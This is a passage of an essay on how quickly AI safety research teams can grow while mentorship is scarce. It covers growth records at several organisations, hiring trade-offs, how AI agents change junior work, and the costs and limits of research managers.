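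Shah mentioned no strain on supervision. He thought the team's output per person was similar to or better than that of other AI companies, partly because it had published about as many AGI safety papers as Anthropic over 2023 and 2024 with what was probably a smaller team. He called the comparison a very dumb baseline and admitted he was biased. Paper counts also don't measure whether recruits were learning to choose good projects.

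The mentoring that team members did outside the team is more informative. About ten of them did a substantial amount, and over the previous year they had supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. The team probably would not have supervised so many outsiders if its own recruits had been short of supervision. Growth of 37% also looks less dramatic as a headcount, since the team gained between 8 and 14 people in 2024, or about one for each of those ten mentors.

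### Growth at Anthropic

Kidd's figure for Anthropic is much higher. He said in January 2026 that its Alignment Science team, one of the company's safety research teams, was growing "at 3x per year", but he gave no headcount or dates.

McAleese estimates that Anthropic had 15 people doing technical safety research in 2022 and 40 in 2025, which is growth of about 39% a year. Tripling every year would have brought the total to 405 by 2025, so even if the 2025 estimate is much too low, tripling can't have gone on for long. Alignment Science may well have tripled in its most recent year, perhaps with transfers from elsewhere in the company, but one such year is poor evidence that a team could sustain that rate.

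Kidd's account does suggest strain. He believed one person on the team had 18 direct reports, and said people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20. A mentor with six hours a week for 18 people could give each 20 minutes, which is far too little for a junior but may be enough for an experienced researcher who mostly needs someone to approve plans. Kidd said such teams need recruits who can quickly become research leads or managers. He thought this was why many people who had retrained for the field couldn't get hired, even though employers had money and open positions. If he is right, only employers that can attract people who need little teaching can grow at Anthropic's rate.

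### FAR.AI's plan to double

Gleave co-founded FAR.AI in 2022, less than two years after giving his 10–30% estimate, and still leads it. In January 2026, the nonprofit announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year. Its advert for a *Head of Engineering (Research)* allowed 12 to 18 months for the same expansion. Doubling in 12 months is 100% growth a year, and even doubling in 18 months is 59%, about twice the top of Gleave's range.

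Until then, FAR.AI's research team had grown slowly. McAleese put it at 10 people in 2022 and 15 in 2025, which is growth of about 14% a year. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI was doubling each year, but that seems to describe the plan, or perhaps the whole organisation. FAR.AI had more than 40 staff by the time it wrote the advert, but many of them ran events, a shared office and operations, so total headcount is a very poor measure of how fast its researchers were taking on juniors.

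FAR.AI's job adverts show unusually clearly how it planned to manage growth. It planned to go from three research teams, which it calls pods, to five. If all technical staff belong to pods, the average pod would grow only from five people to six, but FAR.AI would need two more people able to lead one. The new head would spend about 90% of their time on management, coach the pod leads and be accountable for their progress. FAR.AI asked for at least three years' experience managing technical teams, including some managing other managers, and expected most candidates to have more than five. It also advertised for its first in-house recruiter, who would handle five to eight searches at a time.

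These hires should relieve the pod leads of much of the hiring and planning, but they don't provide scientific direction. FAR.AI was adding to the demand for that direction by planning to train at least 20 fellows a year. If each stayed for six months, ten would be present at any time, or two more people in each pod.

Gleave may have changed his mind, or he may expect to hire people trained at other organisations, which his original argument allowed for. The announcement doesn't give the mix of juniors and experienced researchers among the 15 new researchers. The plan contradicts his 2020 advice if most of them are juniors, but not if most are experienced. Either way, FAR.AI's funders evidently don't insist on a 30% limit.

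### Organisations that started from almost nothing

Some of the fastest growth on record has been at organisations founded in 2023 or later. McAleese estimates that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had 50 technical staff, METR had 31 and Apollo Research had 19. All three started in 2023. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, started in 2024 and already had 29.

None of these organisations could have grown this fast by training its own mentors. If a junior takes about four years to become a mentor, a beginner who joined METR in its first month would still have been learning in 2025. The organisations must have started with researchers trained elsewhere and kept hiring more of them. In the growth formula, nearly all of their early growth came from h, the hiring of outside mentors. Their record therefore doesn't show that an established team could grow as fast by hiring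 mostly juniors.

MATS has had the fastest and longest-running growth. Kidd said it had doubled every year of its history, and its cohort sizes support this. He took part in the first research programme and remembered about five people in it. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows. That is 24 times as many in about four and a half years, or almost exactly a doubling each year.

But MATS also had 100 mentors that summer, slightly fewer than it had fellows. Most of the mentors work for other organisations, which had already trained them. MATS therefore shows that a training programme can double every year for as long as it can borrow mentors from elsewhere. Even then, growth may have lowered the quality of fellows. Kidd and one of his critics disagree about whether it has.

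A research organisation can become more influential without growing. Redwood Research shrank from 12 people in 2022 to 10 in 2025, by McAleese's figures, but did some of its most influential work in those years. That work was on "AI control", ways of using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

### The comparison with frontier AI companies

Kidd used the companies that build the most advanced AI systems to argue that the field had been too cautious. He recalled an influential memo from 2022 that opposed building a mass movement around AI safety, because newcomers would dilute the quality of the field. The companies then grew two to three times a year, he wrote, "apparently unconcerned by dilution". (He added in the comments that he didn't think this was good for the world, only that it was bad for safety work to fall behind.)

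The comparison shows that an organisation can hire at that speed and continue to function, but it doesn't tell us much about mentorship. Kidd gave the rate for whole companies, which hire engineers, salespeople and lawyers who already know their jobs. They also pay enough to take experienced researchers from universities and each other. One of McAleese's commenters estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable was growing by only 30–40% a year. If so, a company that triples its research staff is mostly hiring existing researchers from elsewhere.

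A single safety organisation can gain mentors by hiring them from other safety teams, but this doesn't increase the total number of mentors in the field. A manager with a generous budget may therefore be able to grow a team by 100% in a year while the field can grow by only 25%, but partly by taking mentors away from juniors on other teams.

### Reading the record

The table gathers the cases. A team that doubles in a year has grown by 100%, and one that triples has grown by 200%.

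| Team and period | Size | Growth per year | Who joined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind AGI safety, 2023 | From about 16–26 | 39% | Mix unknown | Shah and colleagues |
| The same team, January to October 2024 | To about 30–50 | 37% in about ten months | Mix unknown; engineers were the first priority in 2025 | Shah and colleagues |
| Anthropic, all technical safety, 2022–25 | 15 to 40 | 39% | Mix unknown | McAleese's estimates, probably too low for 2025 |
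| Anthropic Alignment Science, around 2025 | Unknown | 200% | People who could soon lead or manage | Kidd, on The Cognitive Revolution |
| FAR.AI researchers, 2022–25 | 10 to 15 | 14% | Mix unknown | McAleese's estimates |
| FAR.AI researchers, plan from 2026 | 15 to 30 | 59–100% | An experienced manager and a mix of researchers, plus fellows | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*; *Head of Engineering (Research)* |
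| Redwood Research, 2022–25 | 12 to 10 | −6% | Not applicable | McAleese's estimates |
| UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, 2023–25 | 0 to 50, 31 and 19 | No meaningful rate | Probably many people trained elsewhere | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| MATS cohorts, 2021–26 | About 5 to 120 fellows | 100% | Juniors, with borrowed mentors | Kidd's recollection and MATS |

Only the Google DeepMind and MATS rates come from the organisation's own account of its past growth. MATS doubled with borrowed mentors, so the Google DeepMind team is the more useful comparison for an established team of 20 to 50 people. It started at a reasonable size and kept up the pace for nearly two years. Its record suggests that such a team can modestly exceed Gleave's range without obvious trouble, at least if it belongs to a rich company and can choose among very strong applicants.

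Percentage growth rates are much less informative for smaller teams. One new recruit increases a team of four by 25% and a team of 40 by 2.5%, but needs the same amount of supervision in either. Two founders who can both mentor might take on four juniors in their first year, growing the team by 200% with only two juniors per mentor. If they added another four the next year, growth would fall to 67%, which looks more cautious, but each founder would now have four juniors to supervise.

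A small team does better to count juniors per mentor and check after each round of hiring that the number doesn't exceed its mentoring capacity. The same count helps a larger team that wants to copy another team's growth rate, because a 40% rate that is modest when half of the recruits can already mentor would be reckless if none of them could.

Successful organisations are also over-represented in the published record. Organisations tend to publish growth figures when they are recruiting or have just raised money, as Google DeepMind and FAR.AI did, and Kidd gave his while arguing that the field needed more organisations. McAleese's 2022 list of 17 organisations helps correct for this because he drew it up before anyone knew which would do well. By 2025, by his estimates, seven had more technical staff, one had the same number and five had fewer. Three had closed or stopped doing technical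 research, and one was missing from the new list.

Most of those declines may have had nothing to do with growing too fast, since founders move on, funding ends and universities close institutes. But the failures that matter most to someone choosing a growth rate would be hard to find in this record. For example, a team that grew from 12 to 25 in 2023, overwhelmed its mentors and shrank back to 12 by 2025 would look the same in McAleese's two counts as a team that had never tried to expand.

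## Choosing whom to hire when supervision is scarce

How fast a team can grow without overwhelming its mentors depends partly on whom it hires. Many AI safety organisations have responded to scarce supervision by hiring only people who need very little of it. This protects their mentors' time this year but reduces the number of people learning to be mentors.

### What employers told MATS

In late 2025 John Teichman held 23 interviews for MATS Research with hiring managers, research leads and funders. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and foundations, mostly on technical safety. They described a major shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even with enough money, an organisation could give each senior researcher only a few juniors before quality fell. Employers therefore looked for recruits who could set their own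 research agenda and contribute almost at once.

Hiring mistakes also do more harm when supervision is scarce. If a recruit turns out to need five hours of a mentor's week instead of one, the extra four probably come out of the mentor's time with juniors already on the team. An employer short of mentors therefore has good reason to turn down someone who might be excellent but might also need a lot of help.

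Teichman called his findings a synthesis of impressions and did not report how many interviewees named supervision as their main constraint. MATS also chose the organisations, and it has an interest in showing that the field needs its training, although a finding that employers can't absorb juniors does little to promote training more of them. The interviews show that several kinds of employers are short of supervision, but we can't use them to estimate what share of employers are affected.

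Some larger organisations were an exception, because they could have supervised more people but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Their managers should probably choose differently from those at a small nonprofit. A brilliant junior who needs two years of teaching may be the best choice for a manager with one post to fill and mentors who have time to spare, but the worst for a manager who has money for five posts and no spare mentoring time.

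### Whether strong candidates are scarcer than mentors

In a 2021 public Q&A, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, instead said he thought the field had plenty of mentorship for extremely promising juniors but too few of them. He had twice met undergraduates at a conference who impressed him so much that he wanted to hire them, and he said he would happily spend ten hours a week managing three more people like that. He thought mentorship was more of a limit for people who were merely very good, such as the top quarter of Stanford undergraduates by research ability. He wanted most promising students to learn a specific skill first, such as programming really well, because they could do that without much help and would then have something to offer a senior researcher.

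Ten hours for three people is about three hours and twenty minutes each, slightly more than the example team's three hours for an ordinary junior. So Shlegeris didn't expect exceptional juniors to need less of his time. He was willing to find more time for them, presumably by giving up other work. Mentoring capacity is therefore less fixed than the growth formula makes it look, because the hours a mentor has available depend partly on who wants them. (He was describing what he would do, which may differ from what he would have kept up for a year.)

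More recent evidence from fellowships fits both diagnoses. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many take fewer people than they have room for. Both claims rest on the author's own research, unpublished at the time. The empty places suggest that mentors had capacity left but couldn't find enough applicants they thought worth the time, even among thousands. But one reason to turn an applicant down is that they would need too much supervision, which is what Teichman's interviewees described.

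Programmes also miss good people by accident. The same review points out that staff have very little time for each application and that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance. If scores and true ability both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, a programme that admits the top 3% by score will admit only about one in five of the applicants who are truly in the top 3%. Some programmes with empty places have probably rejected people who deserved them.

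The same team can be short of both exceptional candidates and time to mentor good ones. Imagine a mentor who has time for two juniors and receives 100 applications, one from an exceptional candidate and 20 from good ones. The mentor takes the exceptional candidate and one of the good ones. They would make time for three more exceptional people, but there aren't any, and they turn away 19 good ones for lack of time. If asked what limits the team, the mentor will answer according to which group comes to mind.

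To find out whether hiring is limited more by supervision or by a lack of candidates the team wants to hire, a manager can imagine that a mentor gains five free hours a week. If the team would then make an offer to the best person it recently turned down, it is short of supervision. If it still wouldn't, extra mentors will add little, and the team should work on attracting better candidates or recognising the good ones who already apply.

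### Experienced researchers and juniors compared

A team that wants to grow can hire experienced AI safety researchers, experienced researchers from other fields, or juniors. The figures in the table are rough guesses, except those for the junior, which are taken from the example team.

| Recruit | Mentor's time needed | Time before they can mentor | Effect on other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
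| Experienced AI safety researcher | About an hour a week for a few months | Three to six months | Another team may lose a mentor |
| Experienced researcher from another field | About two hours a week until they can mentor | One to two years | Little loss to AI safety, which may gain a mentor |
| Junior | About three hours a week, more in the first year | About four years | Usually small |

Training a junior to become a mentor takes about 550 hours of a mentor's time, assuming three hours a week for 46 working weeks a year over four years. If half of the juniors become mentors and stay, the team spends about 1,100 hours for each mentor it gains. Someone from another field who needs two hours a week for 18 months takes about 140 hours. Even if half of these recruits return to their old subject, the team spends about 280 hours per new mentor, a quarter as much. However, juniors do useful work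 during their training and cost less to employ.

Experienced outsiders have some of the skills a mentor needs. In the example of the lie-detecting probe, most experienced experimental scientists would have asked to see the prompts, because badly constructed datasets are a problem in every empirical field. They would have been less able to judge whether lie detection was worth a month's work. Gleave's warning that researchers can be hard to move to a new subject also applies to them. An employer should ask what the candidate has already read or tried in AI safety, since someone who has spent their evenings on it for a year is a much safer choice than someone who mainly wants a new job.

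Hiring an experienced safety researcher is the quickest way to raise h, the rate of outside hiring in the growth formula, but it may raise the departure rate at another organisation. If the example team loses one of its six mentors, the remaining five have 30 hours a week for 12 juniors. Each junior's weekly mentoring time falls from three hours to two and a half until the team finds a replacement.

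Not every such hire is bad for the field. Someone who has no juniors because their employer has frozen hiring can start teaching two when they move. A move is more harmful when someone leaves four half-trained juniors for a company where they will supervise nobody. A hiring manager who cares about the whole field can ask candidates whom they supervise now, and can offer to let them keep meeting those juniors for a few months.

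### Finding out how much supervision a candidate needs

A good paper is weak evidence that the fellow who wrote it can work alone. It would look much the same whether the fellow or a mentor chose the question, noticed the flaw in the first experiment and decided when to stop.

Employers in the MATS interviews therefore relied most on having worked with the candidate, and next on recommendations from people whose standards they knew. They found ordinary academic references of little use, and MATS reported their complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Interviewees suggested that mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

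A hiring manager can learn much of this from a short call with the candidate's mentor. Useful questions include how many hours a week the mentor spent on the candidate, who chose the research question, and what the candidate did when an experiment failed while the mentor was away. The manager can also ask how many people the mentor has supervised and where the candidate ranks among them.

References of this kind favour people the field already knows. An experienced physicist with no contacts in AI safety can't supply one, even if they would need little supervision. Employers who rely heavily on such references will tend to overlook these recruits, who could become mentors without being taken from another team in the field. To get evidence about such candidates, employers have to work with them.

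Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials for this purpose. These would let a programme assess four to five times as many people as a fellowship does, but would sacrifice the participants' research output. The ratio is plausible, since a programme could run about 12 trials a year in place of three fellowship cohorts. At three hours a week, a trial takes 12 hours of a mentor's time, whereas mistakenly hiring someone who needs five hours a week instead of the expected three takes an extra 92 hours in the first year. Trials would therefore save mentors time overall if they prevented one such mistake for every seven candidates.

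A four-week trial can show how someone runs experiments and responds to criticism, but whether they choose good projects can take months to become clear. An employer can learn more by guiding the candidate closely for the first two weeks, then holding one short meeting a week. If the work gets much worse in the third week, the candidate probably needs more supervision than the team can give. Many experienced people can't leave a job for a month, so a paid part-time project may suit them better than a full-time trial.

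Fellowships last longer, but interviewees said even three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. They wanted both shorter trials and longer assessments, which makes sense if the short trial screens many people and the long assessment comes before a permanent offer. The extensions that most MATS fellows take should reveal more about a fellow's independence than the original programme does, particularly if the mentor gradually steps back.

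AI assistance has made finished work even harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted work although only one has learned from doing it, and the study's results suggest that contests where AI is banned help to tell them apart. An employer hiring researchers might similarly spend an hour with each candidate, asking them to criticise an unfamiliar experiment without using AI. This conversation should accompany a trial with the usual tools, since the job will involve them.

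### What AI agents change

AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks such as writing and running an experiment, now do much of the work that organisations used to give to juniors. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. His interviewees found that senior engineers used the tools far better than juniors. Seniors noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often built on it until someone had to rewrite the whole thing. Agents have improved a good deal in the year since then, so this problem may matter less now.

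In late 2025, employers most wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments within an established research agenda. But a majority of the technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work.

Agents can now also design experiments, as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows. It used eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that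 baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

This seriously challenges the idea that research taste is beyond AI, but the tasks covered only part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research question and a fast, reliable score, so they didn't test whether a model could pick a problem worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. The experts were also better at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

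The difference matters for the junior with the lie-detecting probe, whose 95% accuracy score was misleading because of how the junior had built the dataset. An agent told to raise that score could have done so efficiently without improving the project. The mentor helped by doubting the score, which the standard TasteVal tasks gave nobody a reason to do.

Models seem to be much weaker at judging which safety projects are worth doing. In August 2026 Anthropic published a separate test, TASTE, made up of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% that guessing would give. Anthropic estimated that other human researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time.

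The human figures also weaken the case for research taste. The researchers' ratings initially matched each other only 53% of the time. Agreement improved after the researchers discussed the proposals and Anthropic kept only the ratings they felt confident about. Experienced people evidently share some judgement, but two good mentors may often give a junior opposite advice.

Agents also leave people with more results to check. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. The scientists also said that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own estimates, and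 most of the research team work at Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI.

At least some of this checking requires expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a correction, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. If a junior researcher can't tell which results need a second look, the mentor has to check them.

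Agents could therefore raise or lower mentoring capacity. Suppose a junior's three hours consist of one hour of technical help and two hours of reviewing results and deciding what to do next. If agents provide all the technical help, the junior needs only two hours, and a mentor with six hours can train three juniors instead of two. But if agents also double the number of results the junior brings to each meeting, and the mentor reviews them all as carefully as before, the junior needs four hours and capacity falls to 1.5 juniors. A manager can tell which is happening from the mentors' calendars. Having juniors check their own results first would help, for example by repeating each experiment and listing the ways the data could be misleading.

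### Junior hiring in other industries

Mentors can now spend the hours they would give a junior researcher on directing AI agents instead. Software companies faced a milder version of this choice earlier, and many responded by hiring fewer juniors.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub, a platform for managing code, when GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to businesses in January 2023. Early adopters were already hiring more than other firms, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of firms' regular contract reviews with GitHub, which were set before Copilot existed. An early review made a firm more likely to buy Copilot but had no obvious connection with its hiring plans.

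Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring was 29% lower after a year, down from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. The firms hired as many experienced software engineers as before but raised their standards, and those recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience. The firms made no more layoffs than usual.

Other researchers dispute how much of the general decline in junior hiring is due to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites an analysis by Iscenko and Millet in which adverts for junior and senior roles in the occupations most exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Raymond and Dillon agree that economic conditions account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Their 29% figure is harder to explain that way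 because it comes from comparing firms in the same economy. But their data end in June 2025, before most companies had AI agents that could finish a whole task.

The type of work seems to matter as much as seniority. Raymond and Dillon found the decline mainly in the junior roles that involved the most coding. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports an experiment that asked managers at 1,435 German firms whether they would use AI instead of hiring a junior. Managers asked about complex tasks, which called for judgement and independent problem-solving, were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale than those asked about standardised tasks. The experiment measured intentions, and few of the firms do anything like AI safety research. Still, both studies suggest that a team with good agents should hire fewer juniors for routine coding and give the juniors it hires more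 responsibility for deciding what to test.

### Where the next mentors would come from

If organisations hire fewer juniors, they will eventually have fewer mentors. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight students or recent graduates and six senior software engineers in South Korea. They concluded that seniors now do entry-level work with AI, so juniors miss the early struggles through which people used to become experts. The sample was small and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, and none of the students or graduates had started work, so the study offers a plausible mechanism but can't measure how much expertise the industry is losing.

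The growth formula shows roughly how many juniors a team needs to keep its number of mentors constant, which happens when pm/T equals a. If half of the juniors become mentors after four years and 10% of mentors leave annually, the example team needs 0.8 juniors per mentor, or about five for its six mentors. If it cut its 12 junior places by 40%, like the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study, growth in the number of mentors would fall from 15% a year to 5%. A manager wouldn't notice at first, because everyone who became a mentor in the next few years would have joined before the cut.

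Hiring mentors from other safety teams would only move the shortage to those teams, though experienced researchers from other fields could do the missing mentoring for a while.

AI may be able to do the mentor's job before today's juniors can. Assuming it takes four years to become a mentor, a junior who starts in 2027 would be ready in about 2031. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If models learn to choose good questions at a similar speed, some of the juniors' training will have been unnecessary. But someone will still need to judge whether AI-run safety research is sound, and an organisation that studies whether AI systems can be trusted has reason not to leave that judgement entirely to them.

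Nobody can settle this with the current evidence, so it seems sensible to keep training at least enough juniors to replace the mentors who leave. For the example team, that would take about 15 of its mentors' 36 weekly hours. The team could use the rest to train more juniors or direct agents, and change the balance as it learns more.

### Whether AI can teach juniors

AI could also ease the shortage by doing some of the teaching. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) compared software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library with and without an AI assistant. The assistant impaired their understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards.

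Developers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the AI assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask questions. Even so, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also notes that across controlled experiments, AI often improves people's work at the time but leaves their later unaided ability the same or worse, and that the result depends heavily on how they interact with it.

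Experienced developers give a more positive account. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Some said they had used AI to learn new skills and take on work previously beyond their reach. But nobody tested what they had learned, and people can easily mistake finishing a task for knowing how to do it. Choudhuri also found that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

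None of these studies measured research taste. A model could help teach it by taking the mentor's place in Olah's exercise of rating research ideas. It could rate hundreds of ideas in an afternoon and explain each rating as often as the junior asked. But if it agreed with experienced safety researchers only 60% of the time, the junior would mostly be learning the model's preferences, and more ratings wouldn't correct that. For now, models are probably more useful for explaining methods and finding related work before the junior meets the mentor.

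Juniors may also lose informal teaching without anyone deciding to stop it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It found that staff now took many questions to its AI model, Claude, before asking a colleague. Some reported fewer chances to mentor, and one said that junior people asked them questions less often. This saves mentors time, but mentors often discover that an experiment makes no sense when someone asks them about its code. The company's Claude Code team later began holding pair-programming lunches, and the team's engineering head told Fortune (2026) that she learned something every time she watched someone else work.

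Agents may help juniors most by shortening the wait for results. If agents cut the time for a real test of an idea from months to weeks, a junior could see the outcome of perhaps ten choices a year instead of three or four. Cutting training time from four years to three would raise the example team's growth from 15% to 23%. Juniors get that benefit only if they make the choices themselves, so a mentor might ask them to write down which experiment they would run and what they expect to find before they consult the agent.

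## Sharing supervision inside the organisation

Some of the work that fills a mentor's six hours a week doesn't need a mentor. An organisation can give that part to research managers, put team leads between its most experienced people and its juniors, supervise juniors in pairs, or have juniors help each other. It can also take on work that needs less supervision. All of these options take somebody else's time, and the evidence that they raise mentoring capacity is weaker than one might expect from how often people recommend them.

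### What research managers do

Most of the published evidence on research managers comes from MATS. Until 2023, it offered fellows optional coaching on planning and productivity. The coaches rarely met mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so nobody was in a good position to notice a problem both fellows had.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes how a staff member in London began meeting weekly with each of Ethan Perez's fellows in autumn 2023. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow needed more computing power, and whether they had any feedback for Perez, then sent Perez a summary. Perez said that these summaries provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS adopted the arrangement for its next cohort of 63 fellows.

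In a typical week in 2025, described in *About my Job*, MATS research manager Cameron Holmes met each fellow for about 30 minutes and spent roughly an hour per fellow on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, tidying notes for the mentor and sorting out logistics. They used part of the meeting to work out what to ask the mentor, which matters because the mentor's own meeting with the fellow is short. According to *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, by another MATS research manager, the default is 30 minutes a week spent purely on research. The research manager handles everything else, from career plans to poor sleep.

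Fellows also tell research managers things they would hide from a mentor, who has a say in whether they stay on. One mentor told MATS that the manager's meetings brought up small problems and dissatisfaction that would otherwise have come out much later or not at all. Holmes left sensitive details out of the notes to mentors, which presumably helped fellows speak freely.

The number of juniors per manager varies widely. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, put it at about six in a recruitment post for MATS. GovAI, which studies AI governance, gives 10–15 in its advert *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. The manager meets each junior weekly, and separate supervisors give feedback on the work. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes three-month posts that each cover five groups of one mentor and three or four juniors, or 15–20 juniors in all.

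At Holmes's rate of an hour and a half a week per fellow, six fellows take nine hours and 20 take 30. MATS managers also run events, build internal systems and help choose mentors, which probably explains much of the gap. Holmes also supervised other research managers and spent less than half of the week on fellows.

### How much they help, and whose time they save

After MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, fellows rated their likelihood of recommending research management at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and mentors rated theirs at 7.7. The median person in each group thought it had helped them get 10% more done. Filan later gave an average of 18% for fellows. He reasoned that a manager with six fellows adds about as much output as one more fellow would, if the numbers can be taken at face value, which he thought plausible but not obvious. The productivity figures are based on people's guesses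 about how they would have done without help, and MATS had no comparison group.

The savings for mentors were smaller. They estimated that research management gave them an average of 8.9 more productive hours over ten weeks, with a median of only four. Of the mentors, 57% said they probably would not have given fellows the same help themselves, so much of the managers' work was help that fellows would otherwise have gone without. That is a good reason to have research managers, but it saves mentors little time.

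Rocket and colleagues argued that research managers would enable mentors to take on more fellows in later cohorts. The winter programme couldn't test this, because a funding shortage had left most mentors with fewer fellows than they asked for.

### What a research manager's salary buys

Suppose a research manager takes on one hour of the weekly mentoring that each junior in the example team needs. Each junior then needs two hours of a mentor's time a week instead of three, so m rises from 2 to 3 and the team has room for six more juniors. As calculated earlier, growth eventually rises from 15% a year to 27.5%, or from 10% to 16.5% if every junior takes exactly four years to train.

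MATS's job advert *Research Manager* (2026) lists a salary of $130,000–180,000 in Berkeley. At an hour and a half per junior, one manager could look after all 18 juniors in 27 hours a week. A salary at the midpoint, $155,000, comes to about $26,000 a year for each of the six extra places.

Once the flow of juniors is steady, six more of them produce an extra 0.75 of a mentor a year, so the team pays about $207,000 in management salary for each extra mentor. Including the cost of the juniors, at an illustrative $100,000 each, brings the total to about $1 million per extra mentor, although the juniors also do several years of research. If each manager can supervise only six juniors, as at MATS, the team needs three managers instead of one, and management salaries alone come to $620,000 per extra mentor.

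But the MATS survey suggests that an m of 3 is optimistic. To reach 3, a mentor with two juniors has to save two hours a week, and MATS mentors gained only about 0.9 hours on average, with a median of 0.4. If the example team's mentors gained the average and spent it all on juniors, m would rise to 2.3 and growth from 15% to 19%. With the median gain, m would rise to 2.1 and growth to 17%. Mentors who employ their juniors may have more work to hand over, since they also deal with pay, promotion and visas. A team can measure how much time its own mentors save by recording their hours for a month before the manager starts and again once the manager has settled in.

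MATS also asked people how large a grant they would have accepted in place of research management. The average answer was $1,711 for fellows and $5,900 for mentors. By these valuations, a manager with six fellows and their two mentors provided about $22,000 of help in ten weeks. Ten weeks' pay at the 2026 midpoint is about $30,000. With 12 fellows and four mentors, the help would be worth about $44,000. The comparison is crude, because the salary also pays for other work and fellows short of cash may put a low price on help. But it suggests that a manager who does no other work should have closer to 12 juniors than six.

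### How research management goes wrong

Managers can be too reluctant to criticise. Holmes found it hard to challenge fellows' plans, and warned that plenty of support with too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that more research experience would improve the manager's work. Holmes thought managers often didn't need a deep technical understanding but did need to see where a project fits in the field.

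A research manager can also end up doing the mentor's job. MATS reviewed its extension programme of April to July 2024, in which 36 fellows continued their projects with research management from two full-time equivalent staff in London. Fellows found the managers more helpful than in the main programme, which MATS attributed largely to mentors being less involved. This may be fine for fellows who are nearly independent. In an organisation that has hired too fast, the same pattern would mean that the only person following a junior's project is a research manager who lacks the expertise to judge its quality.

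In the same review, juniors who had never had a manager were unsure how to use one, and some fellows asked for more active contact so that nobody was overlooked. Only 16 of the 36 fellows answered the survey at the end of the programme, and 18 answered the later one, so the results may leave out those who benefited least. Compulsory weekly meetings, which the original pilot had, seem the obvious way to keep fellows from being overlooked.

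When someone else writes a junior's progress reports, the junior also loses practice at explaining a project clearly to a busy expert, which is part of learning research. Sparing fellows this work makes sense in a ten-week programme, but juniors in a job that lasts years should be writing their own reports within a few months.

Research management roles are hard to fill because, as 80,000 Hours points out, people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* suggests that researchers without a permanent job take one of these roles for three months. They would watch five groups at once and see which mistakes recur, which would take more than a year to learn from their own projects. The piece is deliberately one-sided, and it concedes that they would make no progress on their own research. Still, the contract might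 suit a junior researcher who is a year or so from leading a team, since they would see many more research decisions and their results than they would in their own work.

### Team leads

A research manager leaves scientific direction to the mentor. A team lead takes over some of that direction, so the most experienced people guide a few leads instead of all the junior staff.

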